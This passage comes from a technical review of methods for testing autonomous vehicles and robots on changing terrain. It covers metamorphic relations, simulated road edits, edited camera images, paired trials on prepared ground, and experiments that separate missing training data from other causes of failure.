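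Software testers use expectations like these when they have no known right answer to check against. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (Adigun, Eisele and Felderer, 2022) explains the method with a shop's search page. Nobody can easily confirm that a long list of results is complete, but if a shopper adds a filter for one region, every item on the new list should also be on the old one. The original search is the source case, the filtered search is the follow-up case, and the rule connecting their results is a metamorphic relation. A broken relation shows that there is a fault, but not necessarily where it is.

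The same approach works for terrain. Engineers may not know the best route across a field, but they can require that deepening a ditch never lowers its traversal cost, or that making the ground more slippery never raises the robot's planned speed.

Most relations need a tolerance, because two runs are rarely identical. Adigun and colleagues simulated two drones on separate clear paths and required each to take the same time in both directions, within 3 seconds. The relation failed once, by about 7 seconds, because a drone was slow to register that it had reached a waypoint. The researchers attributed the delay to an overloaded computer, raised the tolerance to 10 seconds and saw no more failures. Their explanation may be right, but widening a tolerance after a failure can hide a real fault. Repeating unchanged runs beforehand gives a better basis for choosing the tolerance.

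The choice can greatly affect the number of reported problems. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, tested simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. The arm's path should stay the same when someone rewords the instruction, changes the brightness or adds an object well away from the target. It should change when someone negates the instruction or moves the target. If the target moves by a distance m, the difference d between the two paths has to satisfy

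αm ≤ d ≤ βm

The lower limit detects a robot that ignores the move, and the upper limit detects one that overreacts.

The researchers made 9,320 follow-up cases from 1,864 successful runs. Checking only whether the robot had completed its task missed 3,527 problems that comparing the paths exposed with a tolerance of 0.1 m, and 882 with a tolerance of 0.3 m. Some of these may be harmless, because a different path can be just as good. On rough ground, the right tolerance depends on the surroundings. A 15 cm shift is trivial in a meadow but could put a wheel over the edge of a ditch.

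### Changing the road in a simulation

*TerrainForge* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) changes the shape or friction of the road in recorded drives and calculates how the vehicles would have moved. It starts from a Waymo car's recording and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, and describes each point of the road by its height, slope and friction. Changes to the shape can add a crest, a dip or a speed hump.

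The recordings don't include the vehicles' pedal positions. For each vehicle, the program therefore searches for the wheel torques that make a simulated vehicle reproduce the recorded speed on the original road. It then freezes those torques and uses them to drive the simulated vehicle over both the original road W₀ and the edited road W₁. The new motion is

τ_new = τ_rec ⊕ [Φ(x₀, U, W₁) − Φ(x₀, U, W₀)]

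Here τ_rec is the recorded motion, x₀ the starting state, U the frozen controls and Φ the vehicle model. The symbol ⊕ means shifting the recorded vehicle along its path, and adjusting its height and tilt, by the difference between the two simulations. If the edit is zero, the result is exactly the recording. Errors in the estimated controls affect both simulations and mostly cancel. Finally, the program reshapes the reconstructed scene and renders the view from the vehicle's new camera position.

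Chen and colleagues compared their vehicle model with CarSim, a commercial simulator of vehicle motion. They held out 21 test cases until they had fixed the model's settings, and the model met all the accuracy limits in 20 of them. In one of these, a car coasting from 50 km/h over a crest slowed to 28.3 km/h in both simulators. In the failed case, a car in a dip came almost to a halt, then rolled backwards in CarSim but stayed still in the new model. This flaw is small for a road study, but an off-road robot that loses momentum on a bank may well roll back.

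CarSim is also a simulation, so the agreement does not show that either program matches a real car on ice. The road model is also limited for off-road use because it represents height, slope and friction but not soil that gives way under a wheel.

**Other vehicles.** A change to the road affects every vehicle that crosses it. The researchers added a crest or dip with 2% slopes to 18 recorded episodes and calculated the gap between the recording car and the vehicle ahead in two ways. One calculation applied the new road to both vehicles, and the other left the vehicle ahead on its recorded path. The largest difference between the two gaps in each episode had a median of 1.52 m for crests and 1.41 m for dips.

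In another scene, with an 8% crest, the two calculations gave opposite results. When the vehicle ahead responded to the crest, it reached it first and slowed, so the gap shrank by up to 3.4 m. When that vehicle was left on its recorded path, the gap appeared to grow by up to 5.3 m. The effect on the minimum gap was smaller. Across the 18 episodes, the 2% edits changed it by a median of 0.12 m for crests and 0.10 m for dips, and in eight episodes it did not change.

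The researchers also simulated 15,758 road edits across 983 braking episodes, in which the car was slowing towards another vehicle, a pedestrian or a cyclist. About 17% of the edits had a material effect, meaning they caused a collision, changed the minimum clearance by at least 0.1 m or changed the final gap by at least 0.5 m. Only 20 edits caused a collision.

A model trained on these results predicts the effect of an edit without running the simulation. On new scenes, its average error in the final gap was 0.27 m for dips and 0.57 m for humps, 40% and 22% lower than the error from assuming no change. Its predictions of minimum clearance were hardly better than assuming no change. The model is useful for choosing which edits to simulate in full, because the 20% of edits it ranked highest contained 80% of those with a material effect. The 15,758 simulations moved only the recording car,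 so they can contain the same kind of error as the gap calculation when the other road user was a vehicle that would also have crossed the edit.

All these results measure how the road affects a vehicle when the controls stay the same, not how a learned policy would react to the road. A policy might brake before the crest, or misread it and accelerate. Another simulation replaced the frozen controls with a simple controller that tried to keep to the recorded speed. An 8% crest or dip then changed the speed by only about 1 km/h, whereas the 8% crest in the earlier scene, with frozen controls, had changed vehicles' speeds by up to 6.2 km/h. The hills were different sizes, so the figures are not directly comparable, but how the vehicle is controlled clearly matters. To test a learned policy, engineers would need to give it the newly rendered images and let it choose new controls at every step.

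### Editing what the camera sees

Engineers can also edit only the terrain in a recorded image and give both versions to a learned policy. This tests the policy's reaction directly, but usually only for a single moment.

**The check-up of six driving policies.** Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, edited road images that contained a pedestrian near the car's path. In one version they removed the pedestrian, and in another they darkened the image to resemble night. They then measured how far each edit moved the policy's plan for the next 2.5 seconds:

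F = average distance between the original plan and the plan without the pedestrian

I = average distance between the original plan and the plan in the darkened image

A policy that reacts to pedestrians and ignores lighting should have a much larger F than I.

To check the edits, the researchers ran a separate pedestrian detector. It found the pedestrian in all the original images, 8.5% of those with the pedestrian removed and 89.9% of the darkened ones. They also pasted repaired patches onto empty road to measure how much the editing itself changed the plans. The change was 5–17% as large as that from removing a pedestrian. For policies with several cameras, they used only frames in which the pedestrian appeared in the front view alone, because a person left in a side view would have made the images inconsistent.

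| Policy | Planned distance compared with human driver | Average F divided by average I | Change in planned speed when darkened | Collisions at 8 m/s, pedestrian visible / removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.23 | +37% | 7.6% / 9.2% |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.23 | +12% | 9.9% / 10.7% |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.47 | −8% | 3.1% / 6.1% |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.23 | +16% | 40.5% / 36.6% |
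| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.44 | −0.3% | 32.1% / 29.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.25 | −2% | 11.2% / 11.2% |

For every policy, darkening the image changed the plan more than removing the pedestrian did. A change in the plan is not always a fault, since drivers may have good reason to slow down in the dark, but three policies planned to go faster.

The last column compares each plan with the pedestrian's recorded path. Seeing the pedestrian made little difference to the collision rate. DiffusionDrive mostly avoided collisions by planning to travel only half as far as the human driver.

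On a second set of 246 scenes, the researchers looked for cases in which a policy would have come within 1 m of the pedestrian if it had not seen them. Because the recording car was stationary in most of these scenes, they also gave the policies a made-up speed of 4 or 8 m/s. They found 787 such cases across the six policies. Seeing the pedestrian both moved the plan by at least 0.5 m and added at least 0.5 m of average clearance in only 15 of them (1.9%).

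The invented speeds could have confused the policies, because the images came from a car that was often standing still. But the result was similar at the recorded speeds, with one success in 53 cases.

Yang and colleagues tested whether findings from Boston held in Singapore. The policies ranked in roughly the same order on planned distance and unnecessary reactions, but many of the values changed. The number of images needed depended on the question. Fourteen were enough to show that darkness moved every policy's plans more than the pedestrian did, but measuring whether a policy responds to danger could take hundreds.

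*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added hazards to recorded road scenes instead of removing them. It defined 21 kinds of hazard, from a pedestrian stepping out to a collapsed road surface, and considered adding each to 850 scenes. A vision-language model classified only 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations as suitable. An editing program added these hazards, and a model then screened the results, leaving 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. People checked 168 of these pairs and accepted 163, so about 3% of the benchmark may still contain unsuitable edits.

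A recorded human route is no longer a valid answer once there is a hole in it. The researchers therefore marked a hazard region on the ground for each scene and checked whether the area swept by the car overlapped it. A plan that entered the region scored zero. For other plans, the score was

min(d / d_safe, 1)

where d is the distance from the hazard and d_safe is the required clearance.

Each of the seven planners entered the hazard region in 78% to 92% of the edited scenes. Impromptu VLA, whose route changed most, still entered it in 79%. DrivoR had the worst result, despite its high scores on NAVSIM.

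The unsafe rate covers only plans made for the edited scenes. Checking how often the original plans crossed the same regions would show how much the planners' reactions helped.

Road-surface hazards make up 17% of the benchmark, or about 540 pairs. Luo and colleagues give separate clearance scores for four planners. On surface hazards, three scored within one percentage point of their overall averages, and DrivoR scored 8.3% compared with 4.9% overall. The planners did badly on damaged road surfaces, but not noticeably worse than on other hazards.

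A policy's internal response to an edit is weaker evidence of safety than its plan. *SparseWAM* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed vehicles ahead of the car, added pedestrians, and changed the weather and lighting. The model's internal representation responded strongly to edits that should affect driving and much less to changes in appearance. This shows that the relevant information reaches the planning stage, but the plan could still be unsafe.

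*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used edited images to predict how often a robot arm would fail to grasp objects. It changed 12 factors, including lighting, background colour and table height. An editing model produced four versions of each original image, and a vision-language model chose the best one or rejected them all.

The method does not run the policy through the whole task. It measures how much each edited image differs from familiar images in the policy's own internal representation, and flags those beyond a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged matched the policy's ordinary failure rate of about 35%. For each changed factor, the predicted success rate is then

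1 − share of edited images flagged

They compared the predictions with more than 500 trials on a real robot. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Each real success rate came from only about 20 trials, so some of this error is sampling noise. The method correctly predicted that a change in table height would lower the success rate far more than a person standing nearby would. In the real trials, the new height cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

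An unfamiliar image is a less reliable sign of failure on natural ground, because a robot can cross strange-looking gravel safely but sink into a bog covered by ordinary grass. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect hidden changes, such as a heavier object that looks the same.

### Paired trials on real ground

Little of this evidence concerns terrain. TerrainForge changes the ground but does not test a learned policy. ExceptionDrive tests learned planners, but only about 540 of its pairs involve the road surface. The check-up changes pedestrians and lighting, and the manipulation studies change objects, instructions and rooms. All the results about the ground come from road driving, so they do not show how an off-road policy would react to mud, loose sand or tall grass.

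Physical trials can fill this gap because real soil supplies both the appearance and the forces. None of the studies above ran paired trials on prepared ground. The robot-arm trials come closest, but they compare success rates between conditions and don't report matched pairs.

To test how wetting clay affects navigation, for example, engineers could prepare 12 clay lanes and divide each into two similar halves. They would toss a coin for each lane to decide which half to wet. Before the robot arrives, they would measure the moisture and firmness of both halves, since the same amount of water may not make every lane equally soft. The robot would use the same software, tyre pressure and battery charge on both halves, and start from a marked position facing an equivalent goal.

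As in stratified testing, the crew randomises the order of the runs. After each crossing, they smooth the ruts or move to a fresh strip. A resettable indoor area such as Verti-Arena makes this easier for small vehicles, although that arena has no mud.

Suppose the robot gets stuck on the wet half of seven of the twelve lanes, also gets stuck on the dry half of one of those seven, and completes the other five lanes. Six lanes then have a failure on the wet half only. If water had no effect, each of those six failures would be equally likely on either half, and the chance of all six being on wet halves or all six on dry halves would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Twelve lanes can therefore be enough to detect a large effect, though not to measure it precisely.

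A few lanes should have two dry halves as controls. If the robot often passes one half and gets stuck on the other, either the halves are not similar enough or the robot's behaviour varies too much for so few trials. Fixing the random seed cannot remove all of this variation, because a real wheel lands in a slightly different place on each run.

### When an edit changes more than the terrain

Image-editing programs often alter things they were supposed to leave alone. Chen and colleagues asked three video-editing models to add a dip or crest to a flat road from a written description. None of the nine outputs they scored for road shape followed the requested profile. One model mostly left the road as it was, and the other two replaced parts of the street. When the researchers also supplied a full depth map of the edited scene, one model produced the right shape at one of three settings, but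 it changed the surroundings far more than the text-only edits did. A policy that reacts differently to such a video could be responding to the new buildings rather than the road.

Testers can check for this problem by measuring how much the image changed outside the intended area. They should also make edits that ought to have no effect, such as the repaired patches on empty road in the check-up.

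Reconstructing a scene can alter the images before anyone edits the ground. *NeRF-To-Real Tester* (Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski, 2024) tests vision software for underwater and flying robots using neural radiance fields, which are networks trained on photographs of a place to render it from new positions. It treats the step from photograph to unedited reconstruction as a separate change with its own effect. A fair terrain test compares the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, because comparing the edited reconstruction with the original photograph would mix the effects of the ground and the rendering. If a robot uses several images in a row, the ground must also keep a consistent shape across them.

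### When appearance and physics disagree

An image editor can paint ice on a road without making it slippery. In TerrainForge, lowering the friction does not change the picture unless someone adds a separate visual effect, so the ground can be slippery without looking slippery. Either mismatch can be useful if the testers intend it.

| | Road looks dry | Road looks icy |
|---|---|---|
| Good grip | Ordinary driving | Tests for needless caution |
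| Poor grip | Tests the response to hidden ice | Tests the response to visible ice |

Testing all four combinations of appearance and friction shows whether the robot fails because it misreads the surface or because it loses grip after reading it correctly. If the robot slides only when the road looks dry, better recognition of ice won't help, and the robot may need to detect wheel slip. Testers should record appearance and friction separately for every run so that the combinations don't get mixed up.

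Some terrain changes are hard to see in the image even when the simulation is right. In TerrainForge, a long 8% climb slowed the car by up to 6.7 km/h, but at first it moved the distant scenery by only 3 pixels because the surroundings rose with the road. A crest with equally steep slopes moved the scenery by about 45 pixels at the same point. A test based only on how much the image changed would have missed the climb.

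### When the combination could not happen

An edit can create a scene that the list of terrain conditions rules out as impossible, such as a deep pond on a steep slope. A policy's strange response to such a scene may reveal little about its behaviour on real ground. Screening the combinations before testing avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues discarded about 81% of theirs this way. Chen and colleagues left out crests and dips that would not fit on the recorded route, and marked unusually sharp ones as stress tests.

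Screening also changes which terrain the results cover. If water can be added realistically only to wide, flat tracks, the test measures the effect of water only on those tracks. Testers should therefore report how many cases they rejected in each terrain condition, and why.

Changing only one factor is sometimes unrealistic. Rain wets the soil, but it also darkens the sky and puts drops on the camera lens. Testers can change all three together to measure the effect of rain, then change only the soil to measure how much of that effect comes from the ground.

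### When the test stops before the consequences

The check-up and ExceptionDrive are open-loop tests. The policy plans from recorded images, but the car does not move and the policy never receives the images its choices would lead to. At 8 m/s, a 2.5-second plan covers 20 m. A policy that would brake just after the plan ends is counted as not reacting. One that plans to slow down gets credit even if the car could not stop on ice.

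In a closed-loop test, the policy sees the result of each action, and its next actions can correct an error or make it worse. These tests take more resources, so engineers can use edited images to find suspicious cases and then run a sample of them in closed loop, first in simulation and then on real ground. They should also run some cases in which the plan looked safe. Testing only the suspicious cases would show how many alarms were false, but not how many failures the image test missed.

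## Finding out whether missing data caused the failure

A robot may fail on mud because its training data included none, because mud is hard for any robot of its size, or because its sensors can't tell firm mud from soft. Paired trials on wet and dry clay can show that water causes failures, but not which explanation is right. The explanation matters because engineers would collect more data to address the first problem, but change the robot, its route or its sensors to address the other two.

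It is easy to blame a failure on missing data. Jia and colleagues describe an off-road test in which ground was wrongly marked as traversable, and they attribute the error to a lack of similar training samples. That explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require a model trained with such samples.

### Training with and without mud

The most direct test is to train the same model twice, once with mud in the data and once without, and run both versions on mud and on gravel. This is a crossed experiment because it combines each training set with each test terrain. Both training sets should contain the same number of hours of data, since otherwise an improvement might come from more data of any kind.

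| Training data | Failures on gravel | Failures on mud | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours without mud | 10% | 40% | 30 points |
| 80 of those hours plus 20 hours of mud | 10% | 18% | 8 points |

Let r₀ be the failure rate of the version trained without mud, and r₁ the rate of the version trained with it. The part of the gap due to coverage is

C = [r₀(mud) − r₀(gravel)] − [r₁(mud) − r₁(gravel)]

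In this invented example, C = 30 − 8 = 22 percentage points. The other 8 points still need an explanation.

The gravel runs show whether the new data helped only on mud. If failures on gravel had also fallen, from 10% to 5%, the second gap would be 13 points and C would be 17. The remaining 5 points of improvement on mud would match the improvement on gravel, so they could come from a general improvement in driving.

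If the 20 hours of mud recordings come from ten farms that are missing from the other training set, the two sets differ in farms as well as mud. Engineers can avoid this by recording wet and dry ground at the same farms and using the dry recordings in the version without mud. They should run the tests at sites that appear in neither training set.

The experiment needs many test runs because C combines four uncertain rates. With 100 independent runs for each combination of model and terrain, the 95% margin of error is about 15 points on the 22 points and about 10 points on the remaining 8-point gap, so the true remaining gap could be zero. With 400 runs each, the margins fall to about 7 and 5 points. Engineers should also train each version several times to account for variation between training runs.

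### Explaining the remaining gap

Coverage may still explain part of the 8-point gap, because 20 hours of mud data may not be enough. Engineers can repeat the experiment with 5, 10, 20 and 40 hours of mud data and plot the failure rate. *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) estimates such curves for one environmental factor at a time. If failures are still falling at 40 hours, more mud data should help. If the curve has levelled off at 18%, something else is probably causing the gap.

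A skilled human driver can help separate the other causes. The driver takes the same robot over the same mud twice, once while walking beside it and once while seeing only its sensor data. If the robot gets stuck both times, the ground may be too hard for it. If the driver succeeds only when walking beside the robot, the sensors are probably missing something important. The driver's failure does not prove that the mud is impassable, because a better controller might get through.

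*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) gives a mathematical version of this breakdown for prediction errors. It divides the gap between two groups into differences in noise, bias and variance:

gap = |(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

The subscripts refer to the two groups, such as gravel and mud. Noise N is the error that even the best possible model would make with the same inputs. Bias B is the error from a learning method that consistently misses part of the pattern, and variance V is the error that depends on which examples the model happened to train on. More examples mainly reduce variance. If the noise differs between groups, no model can be expected to close the gap without extra information, unless it departs from the best possible predictions. If a robot's camera cannot tell deep mud from shallow, a probe or wheel-slip measurements might provide that information. The formula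 covers mistakes in judging the ground, but not failures in which the robot judges it correctly and then loses its grip.

*Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* includes only half of the crossed experiment. It tests a model that predicts a vehicle's motion over the next five seconds. The 2.2 hours of training data contained no snow, while 34% of the test data came from winter driving on thick ice and snow 15 to 23 cm deep. The model's mean squared position error was 1.74 m² on snow and 1.21 m² on the whole test set.

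Missing snow data could explain the difference, but a simple physics model with only a few settings fitted to recorded drives also did worse on snow (2.68 m² compared with 2.10 m²). Snow may be harder to predict, or the fitted settings may not suit it. A second model trained with snow would help separate these explanations, but the study doesn't include one.

The same study shows that better information about the ground can reduce errors without any snow in the training data. When the researchers used a neural network to fill the gaps in patchy maps, the error on snow fell from 2.45 to 1.74 m². That network had its own training data, so coverage could still have contributed to the improvement.

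### More places or more hours

The largest experiment on training coverage in real navigation used sidewalk robots. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on recordings from a game in which people drive small robots over the internet. After removing stretches where the robot stood still or sensor readings were missing, they had 4,565 of about 8,000 hours left, from 161 locations in 35 countries. At each location, different players had driven roughly the same route many times.

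The main policy takes one camera image and the distance and direction to a goal, and produces speed and turning commands for the next second. It has no map. The researchers tested it in Wuhan in China, Kisumu in Kenya, Port Louis in Mauritius and Selebi-Phikwe in Botswana. They removed all training data from within 95 km of these sites.

The test routes had 30 segments of 30 to 90 m each, and every policy attempted each segment three times. An attempt failed if the robot hit something and could not free itself, left the route with no chance of recovering, or needed a person to intervene to prevent harm. Across all the experiments, the robots drove 125 km in about 120 hours.

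For the main comparison, Suomela and colleagues trained 21 policies on subsets of the data, varying the number of locations and the hours from each. For example, 128 hours of data could come from 8 locations with 16 hours each or 64 locations with 2 hours each. Larger subsets contained the smaller ones.

With the total held at 128 hours, failures fell as the number of locations X rose, following the power law

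Y = βX^(−0.229)

where Y is the failure rate and β is a constant. Doubling the number of locations multiplies failures by 2^(−0.229), or 0.853, a reduction of about 15%. Going from 8 to 64 locations is three doublings, which should reduce failures by about 38%. To halve them, a team would need about 21 times as many locations. The trend had not levelled off at 64 locations, but that doesn't guarantee that it would continue over such a large increase.

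More hours of data from the same locations added almost nothing, and the benefit seemed to have levelled off by about two hours per location. Each policy went through its training data twice, so the policies with more hours per location also had the advantage of more training steps, yet they still did no better.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, describes a similar pattern for handheld grippers. Policies improved as the number of environments and objects in training increased, but extra demonstrations in the same environments stopped helping beyond a threshold. According to the survey, controlled studies of this kind remain rare in robotics, and it recommends more experiments that vary the amount and diversity of data independently.

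The policies trained on 8 locations did worse than expected from the trend. In Kisumu, they got stuck spinning in circles. Adding more locations fixed the problem, and Suomela and colleagues concluded that data quality differs between locations. Each larger subset included the smaller ones, so the experiment tested only one sequence of locations. Training on several random sets of 8 locations would show how much performance depends on the number of locations and how much on which ones are chosen.

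Another comparison comes closer to training with and without the missing condition. The researchers trained one policy on 3,600 hours of data from 153 locations, and another on the same data plus 25 hours from each test site. They also trained a separate policy for each site on only its own 25 hours.

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Average distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
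| 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| 153 other locations and the test sites | 0.67 | 123 m |
| One test site only | 1.86 | 39 m |

The second policy needed 22% fewer interventions. The extra 100 hours increased the amount of data by less than 3%, so the improvement probably came from where the data was recorded. However, at three of the four sites the new recordings included the test route, so some of the improvement may have come from training on that route.

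Most of the interventions remained even with local data. The first policy's most common failure was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn or not turning around when the goal changed. Suomela and colleagues suspect that noisy compass readings in the training data and the policy's inability to plan far ahead caused this. Training data from more locations might not fix either problem.

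Policies trained on a single site tended to ignore the goal and repeat the route in their training data. This worked fairly well in Kisumu, where the test route never visited the same place twice. In Wuhan, where the robot passed the same central point several times with different goals, it often took the wrong branch. The Selebi-Phikwe policy only drove straight ahead and completed no segments. Selebi-Phikwe was the only site whose local data did not include the test route, but the researchers could not determine the cause of the failure. A policy can therefore fail completely even at the site where all its training data was collected.

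Suomela and colleagues measured diversity by the number of locations. Their project page describes urban, suburban, park, campus and rural settings, but they do not sort the results by surface. A new location may bring new ground, but two locations on different continents may both have dry concrete pavements. A new location also brings new buildings, light, route shapes and players, and usually another robot. Some of the robots had faulty compasses. The experiment shows that adding locations reduced failures, but not which of these differences mattered.

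The study also used only four test sites. Each policy made 90 attempts at the segments, which gives a 95% margin of about 10 percentage points for a success rate near 50%, even if the attempts were independent. The trend across many policies is more reliable than a comparison between any two. The researchers suggest repeating the study off-road, where the amount of data needed from each place could be very different. Two hours of data might cover most of what happens on a pavement but miss the conditions in a field during the wet season.

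### Scaling up simulated streets

In simulation, researchers can choose how many places to build and how much to vary each one. For *UrbanVerse*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) turned 32 city-tour videos from 24 countries into simulated streets. They made five variants of each street, with the same layout but different objects, ground textures and sky.

They then trained policies by trial and error on 1, 8, 16 or 32 layouts, with five variants of each, making 5, 40, 80 or 160 scenes. They tested each policy five times in each of 10 new scenes designed by artists. Success rose with the number of layouts, slowly at first and then more sharply, and the failure rate again roughly followed a power law. Success also rose when they kept all 32 layouts and increased the variants of each from one to five.

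The second result and the sidewalk study, in which more data from the same places hardly helped, are both consistent with the idea that new data helps when it differs from the existing data. The simulated variants changed how each street looked, whereas the extra sidewalk recordings mostly repeated a route.

The number of scenes rose with the number of layouts, so that comparison does not separate quantity from diversity as well as the sidewalk study does. Liu and colleagues' comparison with computer-generated streets is more informative. They trained other policies on the same numbers of scenes made from fixed templates, and those policies improved very little as scenes were added. With 160 scenes each, the policy trained on streets from videos succeeded in 41.9% of the artist-designed tests, and the policy trained on template streets succeeded in 9.1%. A team could therefore build many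 more scenes and gain little if the scenes all follow the same few patterns.

Policies trained directly on the test scenes succeeded in only 26.5% of runs when the routes changed. As with the single-site sidewalk policies, training in the test location did not make navigation reliable.

The ranking held on 16 real streets, where a wheeled robot succeeded in 77.1% of runs with the policy trained on video-based streets and 18.8% with the one trained on template streets. These tests compared only the finished policies, so they do not show whether the power law holds outside simulation. The simulated roads and sidewalks are also textured planes, so the policy can learn from different textures how the ground looks, but not how wheels sink into it.

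### Splitting an error into its parts

Retraining is expensive, and engineers can often narrow down the cause by first finding which part of the system failed. For example, in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*, Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2025) took models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on 10,547 images from six continents. The models had to outline each object and name its class.

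One model's outlines of buses had an average overlap with the true outlines of 0.43 in Europe and 0.17 in Africa. A bus with the right outline but the wrong label scored zero, so a low score could mean that the model had missed the bus or had labeled it a car.

To separate these errors, Nair and colleagues merged classes that the models often confused. They grouped cars with buses and trucks, motorcycles with bicycles, and pedestrians with riders. A bus that was outlined well but labelled as a car now received credit for its outline. The table shows the overlap scores for that model before and after merging.

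| Object | Europe, before | Africa, before | Gap | Europe, after | Africa, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

For buses, nearly all of the gap came from mislabeling. The model outlined African buses almost as well as European ones but often labeled them as cars. Many were minibuses, which resemble large European cars or vans. For trucks, most of the gap remained after merging the classes, so mislabeling explains less of it.

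Merging reduced the variation in bus scores across continents by 90% for the model in the table and by 29% for another. But it increased the variation by 32% for a third model, which drew boxes instead of outlines, because that model's scores rose more in Africa and North America than in Europe. The African sample had only 154 images and 80 buses.

This method locates the error but doesn't prove that missing data caused it. For example, annotators in Europe might label minibuses as cars, so the model may have seen many minibuses and learned a different naming rule. Replacing some of the training images with African street scenes, while keeping the total number fixed, would test the effect of coverage.

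Engineers can divide a terrain failure into stages in a similar way, checking whether the robot found the edge of a muddy patch, named the surface correctly, penalised it suitably when planning a route and then followed that route. They can also replace one stage's output with the correct answer. If a robot gets stuck when using its own terrain labels but avoids the mud when given the correct ones, the wrong labels caused the failure. If it still gets stuck, adding labelled pictures of mud is unlikely to help.

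### An earlier search for the cause

Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) used this kind of substitution in *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*. In vision-and-language navigation, a program follows written directions through photographs of real buildings, moving from one viewpoint to the next. Programs usually did better in buildings from their training data than in new ones. The researchers wanted to explain this gap, which was 8.6 percentage points for their own program.

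The wording of the directions did not explain why the program did worse in new buildings than in familiar ones. Directions for new buildings were about as similar to the training directions as those for familiar buildings were. Even when the directions were equally similar, the program did better in familiar buildings.

The researchers then removed the visual information, leaving only the directions and the network of connected viewpoints. The program succeeded on 38.5% of routes in familiar buildings and 41.0% in new ones. Since familiarity no longer helped, the layout of the connections was not the main cause either.

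The images were the remaining possible cause. Zhang and colleagues split the training buildings so that some areas supplied no training routes. In one version of this split, the success rate was 58.9% on routes that crossed training routes, 52.6% elsewhere in the same buildings and 46.7% in new buildings. They suspected that the program relied on details of each building's style, which its image features captured. To test this, they replaced those features with simpler descriptions of each view.

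| Description of each view | Success in familiar buildings | Success in new buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard image features | 56.1% | 47.5% |
| Probabilities of 1,000 object labels | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| Predicted areas of walls, furniture and other classes | 52.6% | 53.3% |
| True areas of the same classes | 55.6% | 56.2% |

With the predicted areas, the gap between familiar and new buildings shrank from 8.6 points to 0.7, because the program did better in new buildings but also worse in familiar ones. On a dataset with longer routes, the same change cut the gap from 23.9 points to 3.7, and about four-fifths of that reduction came from worse results in familiar buildings. A smaller gap is therefore not always an improvement, so engineers should report the failure rates in both familiar and new buildings.

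The experiment also suggests that the failure may have more than one cause. Changing the image features nearly removed the gap, even though the number of training buildings stayed the same. More buildings might have reduced it too, and *Scaling Data Generation in Vision-and-Language Navigation* later took that approach, with more than 1,200 environments. In the mud example, the 22 points measure how much the added data helps one model. A model with different image features might need less mud data, or gain less from it.

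### Explaining a single crash

The methods so far compare failure rates over many runs, but after one serious crash, engineers may want to know what caused that crash. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) examines this question using a simulated car that steers around obstacles with a neural network. Actual causality is a theory of what caused a particular event, rather than what usually causes events of that kind.

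The method removes obstacles, reruns the simulation and checks whether the same crash happens. It searches for a sufficient explanation, which is a smallest set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are gone. Only obstacles that the car's sensors detected count. The car must also hit the same obstacle as before, because removing one obstacle might cause a different crash.

The explanations for 32 simulated crashes were short. For tracks with 15 obstacles, the median explanation contained three obstacles. Checking every combination took a median of 1,152 simulation runs. A faster version first used 200 random trials to estimate which obstacles mattered most. It needed 399 runs and found equally short explanations.

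A set of obstacles that reproduces a crash is not always the right set to remove to prevent it. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) give an example in which obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause a crash. Removing obstacle 3 alone does not prevent it, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough, but removing 1 and 3 together does. They call this pair a necessary explanation, meaning a set that prevents the crash when removed and contains no unneeded obstacles. In their tests, they did not let the method remove the obstacle the car hit, since that answer would be obvious but unhelpful.

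For a ground robot, this could show which terrain condition to investigate. Suppose a simulated robot gets stuck on a muddy bank beside a fallen log. If removing the log prevents the failure and drying the mud does not, engineers should look first at how the robot handles logs. The published method would need changes to do this, because it treats the track's shape as fixed and considers only separate obstacles as causes, so it could not identify the bank's slope as a cause.

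These explanations don't cover training data, because the method doesn't change it. A controller trained on thousands of fallen logs and one trained on none could crash in the same way and receive the same explanation. To find out whether more examples of logs would have prevented the crash, engineers would have to change the training set and train a new controller.

Data attribution estimates the effect of such changes without retraining each time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) defines a training example's effect as the change in performance if it were left out. An influence function approximates this by calculating how performance would change if the example's weight in training changed slightly. *CUPID* (2025) applies the idea to whole demonstrations, estimating how much each one affects a robot policy's expected reward.

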